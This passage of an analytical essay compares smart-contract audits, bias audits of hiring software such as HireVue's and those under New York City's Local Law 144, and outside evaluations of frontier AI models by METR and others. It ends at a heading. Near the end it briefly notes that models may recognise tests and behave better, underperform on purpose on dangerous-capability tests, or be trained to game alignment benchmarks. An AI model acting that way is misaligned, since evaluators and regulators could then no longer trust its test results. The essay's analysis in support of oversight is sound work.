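Sherlock's pool would have been unsafe even if its cover had been priced correctly, because it had too few clients. An ordinary insurer can absorb a large claim because thousands of other customers have none that year. After paying Euler's claim, Sherlock had $2.9 million left to back $16.5 million of cover for almost a dozen protocols. At 3%, that much cover would bring in about $495,000 a year, so Euler's claim equalled nine years of premiums. Sherlock's stakers had also lost $4 million in an unrelated loan default, so Euler was not the only cause of its problems.

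Capital is also expensive. Sherlock was paying stakers about 19% a year. If it had kept a dollar in reserve for every dollar at risk in Euler, it would have paid stakers about $37 million a year while collecting $5.9 million in premiums at 3%. Using the same dollar to back several protocols is much cheaper, but two thefts close together can then empty the pool.

Sherlock's advertised cover has since become much smaller:

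| Offer | Most that Sherlock would cover | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| With its early contests | $10 million | Every audit client |
| With backing from Nexus Mutual | $2 million, plus $200,000 towards a bounty | Clients buying a package |
| Sherlock Shield, original terms | $500,000 for bounties and exploits together | Every audit client |
| Sherlock Shield, 2026 terms | $500,000 | Clients whose code qualifies |

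Sherlock said in *Introducing Sherlock*, a post on Nexus Mutual's forum, that the package often cost less than a competitor's audit alone. But $500,000 is only about 2.5% of the loss from an average breach.

The 2026 terms also reduce the cover as the auditors find more flaws. Each medium-severity flaw counts for one point and each high-severity flaw for five, and the type of audit multiplies the total. Two high and three medium flaws make 13 points, enough to cut the cover to $50,000 under Sherlock's "minimum" audit. At 30 points or more, the cover is limited to $1,000.

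This makes sense as pricing, because code with many known flaws probably has more that nobody has found. It also gives Sherlock a reason to report every flaw, since each one reduces what it might have to pay. But it gives the client a reason to argue for lower severity ratings, and it leaves depositors with less protection when the code is probably riskier.

Depositors can't rely on the cover. Sherlock does not guarantee the money will be available. Its contracts are with protocol teams, and it warns that users "should not assume they will be reimbursed". It also tells clients not to imply in public that users are sure to get their money back.

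Separate insurance can help individual depositors more directly. Nexus Mutual paid nine Euler users about $2.4 million. When the hacker later returned most of the stolen money, eight of the nine agreed to repay Nexus Mutual, so the cover had mostly served as a loan. But these users had bought their own cover, and their claims came to little more than 1% of the theft.

### Checks on the rest of the business

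Much of the money is lost because keys are stolen or staff are deceived, and more code review will do little to prevent either. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit group of crypto security specialists, has written a certification standard for operational security, meaning how a team protects its keys, computers and accounts. It published a draft for comment in November 2025.

Audit firms can now assess clients against it. Bonuccelli explains in *Beyond the Audit* that an ordinary audit seldom covers who holds the signing keys, whether an attacker could tamper with how new code goes live, or who makes decisions in an emergency at night. Bonuccelli works for Dedaub, which sells these assessments.

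He also used AI to classify 135 thefts since January 2024, a different set from the 135 incidents in the ack3 data. Operational failures caused about a third of the thefts and two-thirds of the $4.9 billion in losses. Without the largest theft, their share of the losses falls to 53%. In the first eight months of 2026 their share was 34%, so the need for certification is real but varies widely from year to year.

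SEAL's standard changes what the reviewer examines and who writes the rules, but the client still pays the reviewer, since Dedaub offers the assessment to its own clients. A shared standard should make it harder for a client to leave out awkward questions, as long as somebody pays to keep it up to date.

SEAL has had difficulty funding its projects. In a funding round that opened in September 2026, three of them sought a combined $370,000 for threat intelligence, public information about protocols' audits, and security frameworks. By late November they had raised $206, according to *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026). Publicity brought the total to about $47,000, but each project was still short of the 25% it needed to qualify for matching money from a larger fund.

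SEAL has other donors, including the Ethereum Foundation and the investment firm a16z, so one bad round doesn't mean it is about to close. But the whole target was less than a tenth of what Compound alone agreed to pay OpenZeppelin for a year. A protocol that pays for an audit gets a report with its own name on it, but donating to a public standard helps its competitors just as much as itself.

#### Monitoring

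Monitoring software watches a protocol's transactions and warns the team, or pauses the contract, when something looks wrong. In 2026, Hacken found that only 9% of 1,427 projects had it. Hacken sells such software, so it has an interest in reporting low adoption.

A continuing service gives the seller a reason to keep watching after launch. It would have been most useful at Nomad, where the thefts went on for hours. It is less useful when an attacker needs only one transaction, as Runtime Verification notes happened at Kelp DAO, because the money is gone by the time an alert arrives. Software that blocks suspicious transactions in advance can avoid this delay, but every false alarm stops honest customers from using their money.

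#### Badges tied to the code

A cheaper reform is to show which code each audit covered. Lido, a large crypto protocol, publishes a table for some of its products that lists the auditor, date, scope and commit of each audit. One contract appears twice because the auditor reviewed it in April 2026 and again in May after an update. An engineer can compare these commits with the live code. Like CertiK's Verified Contract badge, the table makes it harder for a project to replace its code and keep the credit for the old audit.

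### AI tools and the age of an audit

AI has made a first review of code much cheaper. In September 2025, Zellic (2025) introduced V12, an automated auditor, and published examples of flaws that V12 could detect but that earlier auditors had missed and thieves had exploited. The test favoured V12, because Zellic could choose its examples after the thefts had revealed the flaws.

Sherlock's Audit Engine combines general-purpose AI models, specialised AI auditors and human researchers in one review. Sherlock tested it on software for the Polygon blockchain, with more than 200 participants. It reports that AI auditors were among the best at finding a large share of the flaws, but that no participant came close to finding them all. Sherlock benefits from this conclusion because it sells the combination, and it didn't publish the underlying numbers with it.

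Finding possible flaws now takes little effort, but somebody still has to check them. AI tools can produce many duplicates and false alarms, so some of the work moves from searching to judging. Sherlock uses AI for much of the judging too.

The effect on demand for audits is mixed. Clients may pay less for routine checks that their own programmers can now run, which would fit the fall in demand for leading auditors after ChatGPT's release. But Sherlock said in August 2026 that it had a backlog of orders for Audit Engine, and S&P Global agreed to buy OpenZeppelin the following month. Buyers evidently still value a firm that organises the work and puts its name to the result.

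AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026) gives no reason for Code4rena's closure. The closure is consistent with AI replacing researchers who compete to find common mistakes, but the platform had waived its fees and could have failed regardless of AI.

Better tools also make old audits less valuable, even if nobody changes the code. An audit removes the flaws that reviewers could find with the time and tools they had. What remains is safe only while it is too hard to find or not worth the effort. For a thief, a search is worthwhile if:

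chance of finding a usable flaw × amount the thief could take > cost of the search

Suppose an audited protocol holds $400,000 and a thorough search has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw. The search is worth $20,000 to a thief. If the search costs $50,000 in skilled work, a rational thief will leave the protocol alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the protocol becomes an attractive target even though its code and audit badge haven't changed.

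Small protocols have the most to lose from this change, because many were never worth a skilled attacker's time. In one week of November 2026, SEAL's contributors worked on 85 cases with losses of about $38 million, an average of roughly $450,000 per case. Many thefts are thus far smaller than the famous ones, though these figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

Defenders can use the same tools, and a team can now afford to repeat a basic review every month. But the team has to fix every serious flaw, because a thief needs only one. If the team cannot change an old contract, it can only ask depositors to withdraw their money.

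Sherlock says that today's best approach to AI security "may be outdated within months". Sherlock has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells repeat reviews, but if the claim is even roughly right, a badge should have an expiry date. In the ack3 cases where auditors had reviewed the exploited code, most of the audits were more than a year old by the time of the theft, so a one-year badge would already have expired.

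## Have audits of AI systems been used as marketing?

Some companies have used audits of their AI systems as marketing. The best-documented cases come from hiring software, and they don't show how common the practice is. By contrast, auditors in New York City say that some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private.

### HireVue

HireVue sells software for job interviews. Candidates answer questions on camera or play short games, and algorithms score them on qualities such as adaptability. Customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. After critics accused the software of bias, HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

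The review took place in April and May 2020. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), it covered one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for people early in their careers. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human looked at the rest. The review did not cover the custom tests that HireVue builds around a client's measures of success, such as sales.

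ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, although HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's word about which improvements the company had made. The audit was closer to a structured consultation than to a smart-contract auditor's line-by-line reading of code.

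The review still had some effect on the product. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, mostly because they contained too little speech to analyse. A check prompted by the review found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. ORCAA's report does not address whether the candidates received better scores as a result.

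HireVue (2021) announced the results on 12 January 2021:

| | ORCAA's report | HireVue's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What the review covered | Ready-made tests for early-career candidates | The same |
| How typical that was | "Not necessarily common or representative" of the business | "A representative use case" |
| Main result | "The assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias |
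| Concerns raised | Four areas, with a list of remedies for each | None mentioned |
| Checks on the remedies | None | Not mentioned |

The changes are small, but they all make the result look broader. In ORCAA's sentence, "the assessments" means the ones it reviewed, but with the company's name in brackets, a reader could take the phrase to mean everything HireVue sells. The announcement did name the test ORCAA had reviewed and link to the report, so a careful reader could have found the audit's limits. ORCAA also made the marketing easier by writing a quotable sentence and by praising HireVue, at the end of its report, for having an audit at all.

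Several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's analysis into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates take. ORCAA said it had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case. Passing on a difficult case doesn't show that the other products would pass, though such a case may well be a better test than a typical one. O'Neil said she could not comment.

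HireVue also defended itself by saying that the report was public, but readers had to sign a legal agreement to see it, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Most crypto projects let anyone read their audit reports.

A more thorough audit was possible at the time. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* contrasts HireVue with Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, which gave researchers at Northeastern University its data and source code. They examined seven models, some picked at random from recent clients. They were paid before delivering any results and kept the right to publish. Pymetrics also paid for its audit, so payment by the client alone doesn't make an audit shallow, though the academics had other sources of income and ORCAA depended on such work. Even this audit did not disclose bias statistics for the finished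 models. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity offers a certification course for AI auditors, dismissed both reports as "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

HireVue kept commissioning audits. In January 2023 a consulting firm, DCI, began checking HireVue's algorithms against New York City's new rules. HireVue publicized this audit as its "latest proactive step" while the work was still under way and there were no results to report.

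### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

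impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although it isn't proof. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the software under that law, though it may be breaking others.

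In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits in late 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, and the researchers verified what they found. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

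The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The term "null compliance" in the study's title means that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

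Several auditors said that employers had paid them to audit software the law covered but declined to post the results. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down without explaining why.

Employers had a financial reason to hide a bad result. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. If the auditors are right, the published audits came disproportionately from tools that scored well.

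#### The auditors' view

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or advised on them. Many audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold the client advice on how to improve, which others thought an independent auditor should never do. A few early audits came from another department of the employer, on the theory that a separate department was independent enough.

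One auditor interviewed said the city's guidance included so little about choosing data that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed half its applicants were women because half the population is.

### What the published audits claimed

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of these audits, with 116 audits in 44 reports posted between July 2023 and November 2024. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

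This larger set is less flattering than the first, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That figure is not directly comparable with nine ratios out of 386, because an audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough for it to count. Still, many employers and vendors published unfavourable results, which is hard to explain if the audits were only advertising.

Missing data is a bigger problem than selective publication for anyone trying to interpret the results. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The researchers calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate:

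selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

Suppose the software passes 40 of 100 women and 45% of men. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is then 0.89. Suppose another 100 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected all of them, the true pass rate for women would be 40 out of 200, and the ratio would fall to 0.44. If it passed all of them, the ratio would be 1.56.

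By this method, the true value of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because it assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure drops to 28%.

Some vendors and auditors nevertheless made sweeping claims:

- One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.
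- One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including in audits where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anybody.
- One audit used a dashboard with green, yellow and red markers, and every result was green. It relied entirely on test data, not on records of real applicants.

The law allows test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores are no evidence of how the software treats people.

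A genuine audit may also contain little data from the employer that posts it, because the law lets employers share an audit based on pooled data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools with identical figures, probably because the reports drew on the same analysis. A candidate reading one of them usually could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. Smart-contract badges have a similar weakness when the live code differs from the code the auditors read.

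### Has the city enforced the law?

The city hardly enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City staff had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The team also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

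These figures come from DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DLA Piper advises employers on this law, so it has a reason to stress the risk of a crackdown. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

The department has since become generally more aggressive, and it has more money and staff. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, presented an AI strategy in autumn 2026 that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before investigators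 ask. The alert anticipates tougher enforcement but is not evidence that it has begun. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

### The allegations against Delve

AI companies also display certificates for ordinary data security. The best known is SOC 2, an outside auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. In many SOC 2 audits, the auditor must check that the protections worked over several months. The report does not cover whether an AI model is biased or dangerous, though a customer who sees the logo may not know that.

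Delve, a startup, sells software that helps companies obtain these certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused it in *Delve* of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver published what were described as leaked reports and alleged that the web pages of Delve's customers listed security measures the customers had never put in place. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations included writing auditors' conclusions before the observation period ended and marking protections as effective without evidence. If the accusations are true, hundreds of companies may hold unreliable certificates.

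Delve denies this. It says that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". DeepDelver had named several AI startups as Delve customers, but one of them, Lovable, said it was not.

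Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it. Captain Compliance itself sells compliance services, and a departure would not prove the allegations. The established facts are only that someone made detailed accusations and Delve rejected them, which is too little to count Delve as a confirmed case of a misleading badge.

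The affair does show how one badge can depend on another. Some of the people ORCAA interviewed had minor concerns about data security, such as a breach that exposed candidates' videos. ORCAA noted that HireVue had SOC 2 and two other security certifications, and accepted its assurances because cybersecurity was outside ORCAA's expertise. ORCAA was honest about this, and there is no sign that HireVue's certificates were unsound. But if a certificate is wrong, an auditor who relies on it will repeat the mistake.

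### How common is the practice?

No reliable count is possible, even for hiring software. New York City keeps no central collection of audits, and nondisclosure agreements cover much of the auditing done elsewhere. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, identified 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work, and concluded that a company's claim to have had an audit is hard to verify. The examples above are therefore the ones that happened to become public, and researchers looking for abuses are more likely to write about a boastful press release than a fair one.

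Companies that sell AI software seem to have a stronger incentive to advertise audits than companies that use it. An employer gains few applicants by posting a bias audit and may invite a lawsuit, while a vendor can show the same audit to every potential customer. Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for the audits, yet HireVue and another vendor, Harver, volunteered to arrange them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. The vendors also had a practical reason, since one change to a vendor's algorithm affects all its clients.

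Some vendors also avoid buying audits because they fear what an audit might find. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because a company's lawyers worried she would find a problem the company couldn't fix and could no longer claim not to know about. Crypto projects have less to fear, because they can usually fix the code before launch and then publish the report.

The evidence is thinnest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because none of these cases involves one. Their developers publish safety reports, known as system cards, some of which describe tests by outside evaluators. Researchers could look for the badge pattern by comparing the evaluator's own words with the launch announcement for a range of models, as the table above does for HireVue, and counting the fair summaries as well as the inflated ones. Hiring software is a poor substitute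 for that comparison because a bias audit produces a ratio with a familiar threshold, which a marketing department can easily present as a pass, while a test for dangerous abilities seldom has such a simple result.

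## How far do the lessons apply to the evaluation of frontier AI models?

The lessons about scope and publicity apply well to frontier AI. A developer can quote an evaluator's conclusion and leave out its limits, much as a crypto project can display an auditor's logo without listing the files the auditor reviewed. The lessons about reputation are harder to transfer, because only a few companies need these evaluations and disasters are too rare to show which evaluators are careless. Payment also works differently. The best-known evaluator takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to do most of its work.

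### Who evaluates frontier models, and who pays?

That evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Most of its money comes from donors. Its supporters include the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small share of its funding. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of their models. Even though it refuses fees, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

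Taxpayers fund the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both rely largely on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular, a commercial security firm, also test models for developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contracts behind such tests are usually confidential, so outsiders seldom know what an evaluator may publish. Some of its many authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the stricter audits the paper recommends.

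Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, to place staff inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients, so one contract needn't make it dependent, but it still has a reason to want the contract renewed.

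Embedded evaluators are new. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access any paying customer has. Developers' safety reports sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and evaluators could rarely repeat their tests after a developer updated its system.

### What may METR publish?

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to describe either model as "audited", because the tests had not provided meaningful oversight. Smart-contract auditors have less reason to reject that label, because they profit when clients advertise their audits.

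METR's terms have improved since then, but they vary from one project to the next:

| METR's work | What METR had access to | What the developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation, in METR's view | Everything |
| Frontier Risk Report on four developers | Internal models and non-public evidence | Non-public evidence |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
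| Assessment of how fast Anthropic is progressing, November 2026 | Internal data, staff and tools over eleven weeks | Non-public information, but METR could disclose that it was missing |

The October review concerned misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing. METR had better terms for the November assessment, yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did so to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". An evaluator with deeper access sees more that could be redacted, so its conclusion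 can be better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

METR told readers which kinds of evidence were missing. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, also held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's work was much closer to an investigation than the HireVue review was, though it addressed a single question.

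SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

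METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of METR's independence, though a finding that Anthropic should not release a valuable model would be stronger evidence.

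### What do the rules require?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does not require outside testing. According to *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, delayed until 2030 to give the new industry time to grow. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases.

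The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is reasonable in a young market, but it excuses developers from outside testing when evaluators are scarce.

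In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They will choose those auditors before their control standards are due in January. Crypto had the same problem when the FBI told investors to look for an independent audit without specifying how thorough it should be.

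#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would give evaluators a formal role. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms:

- Evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models.
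- The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls.

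The payment rule would add little, because fixed fees like those in crypto would satisfy it and evaluators would still want repeat business. The reporting rule is more useful, since a crypto client can often keep an embarrassing audit private. But it would apply only to imminent dangers, so it would not require an evaluator that found sloppy safety work to tell anyone outside the company.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected to the limits on blocking a model in Anthropic's draft bill, and that Anthropic promised changes. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and suspects that Anthropic's business interests shaped the draft.

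### How do the two markets differ?

| | Smart-contract audits | Evaluations of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The protocol | Developers, donors or governments |
| Number of clients | Thousands | Roughly half a dozen leading developers |
| Visibility of failure | Thefts appear on a public ledger | Failures may stay inside the company or be hard to trace to a model |
| Can outsiders re-check the work? | Often, because the code is public | They can test released models, but seldom see internal models or records |
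| Who bears the loss | Mainly depositors | Potentially anyone, including people who never used the model |
| Legal duties | Few, and mostly for licensed companies | Disclosure in California, and outside testing under the EU code |

Having few clients makes an evaluator more vulnerable to each of them. If six developers supplied equal shares of its income, offending one could cost it 17% of its revenue. Frenkel expected rating agencies to cultivate a private reputation for leniency in this kind of market. But a leading AI developer that dropped METR would have to explain why to journalists, investors and perhaps Congress, whereas few people notice when a small protocol changes auditors.

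A nonprofit that refuses fees has less reason to please developers, and a government tester doesn't need their business. But donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming results, and a government may want its own country's companies to win. Neither pressure favours passing every model, which is the main danger when the client pays. A developer can still influence an unpaid evaluator by deciding what to show it and whether to give it access again.

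Outside checking, one of crypto's best safeguards, is harder with closed models. After Nomad was robbed, anybody could compare the live code with the version the auditors had read. Nobody outside Anthropic can make a similar check on most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment. Once a developer releases a model, public testing partly makes up for this, because millions of people use the model and some try hard to make it misbehave. Models that a company uses only internally don't get this testing.

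Even a careful evaluator can get the wrong answer about an AI model, because the model may recognise a test and behave better, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A smart contract, by contrast, runs the same way whether or not an auditor is watching. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply teach models to do well on the benchmarks meant to measure their alignment.

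A depositor can read a smart-contract audit and keep their money elsewhere, but someone harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Market pressure from users can't protect people who aren't customers, so the case for legal duties is stronger in AI than in crypto. However, frontier evaluations have more expert readers, including governments, who may notice a weak report before anything goes wrong.

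### How little does a clean record prove?

Suppose an evaluator has cleared 30 models and none has caused a disaster. If each model had the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the probability of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So the record cannot rule out a disaster rate of almost one in ten. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 10%. Lower bounds require far more evaluations:

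| Evaluations without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the disaster rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

METR's *Updates* page lists a total of eight reviews, evaluations and attempts to defeat safeguards from 1 January to 5 November 2026. At that pace, METR would take about 30 years to reach 299.

A clean record is also almost useless for comparing evaluators. Suppose one in 1,000 of the models that a careful evaluator clears causes a disaster, and one in 100 for a careless evaluator. After clearing 30 models, the careful evaluator has a 97% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 74% chance. If we initially thought an evaluator was equally likely to be careful or careless, a clean record should raise our probability that it is careful only from 50% to 57%. Smart-contract audits are easier to judge by results. At a 4% hack rate, an auditor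 with 30 clients has only a 29% chance of a clean record.

The calculation also overstates how much an evaluator's track record can show. Successive models from one developer share training methods and safeguards, so 30 evaluations provide less information than 30 independent trials. And a record built on weaker models may not apply to newer, more capable ones.

Smaller incidents are more common and can reveal something about an evaluator's judgement. In September 2026, METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents, so there are already some cases to study. Governments could check whether evaluators had warned about the weakness involved in each incident. They could also test evaluators without waiting for an incident, by planting known faults in a test system and counting how many each evaluator found.

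Published forecasts and measurements can be scored too, much more easily than a claim like "the risk is low." METR estimated that a measure of the capabilities of Anthropic's models was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Later data may show whether the estimate was sound.

### Which remedies carry over?

#### Scope and date beside every claim

This is the easiest remedy, and some evaluators already do their part. Jurkovic and colleagues begin their review by explaining that it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could repeat that sentence wherever it cites the review.

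However, an AI product has nothing as precise as a commit. Even if the model stays the same, the developer can change its instructions, filters, tools or memory. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption fails. If a product changes every week, nearly every finding might then carry an expiry notice, and readers would learn to ignore the notices.

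A sensible compromise is to agree in advance which changes matter. METR (2026) took a similar approach when Anthropic revised a risk report in the spring, reviewing both versions and promising another review if later changes materially affected its opinions.

A precise statement of scope can also mislead. A developer may run many models, and an evaluator can truthfully report that the public one is well controlled while a riskier internal version goes untested. The statement should therefore list important systems that the evaluator knows of but did not examine.

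#### A right to correct developers' summaries

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why evaluators need this right. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

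The public wording was defensible, as HireVue's was, but it made the findings sound firmer than the evidence justified. Readers learned about the difference only because METR had seen the private report and could publish its comments.

A strong right of correction could make developers share less. A company's lawyers would want to hand over fewer private documents if each one might lead to an embarrassing public comparison. An evaluator that corrected every small exaggeration might also lose its access before it found something important. A contract could reduce that risk by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes. It can't remove the incentive to share less, but the evaluator could disclose that the company had refused its requests.

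#### Payment through a third party

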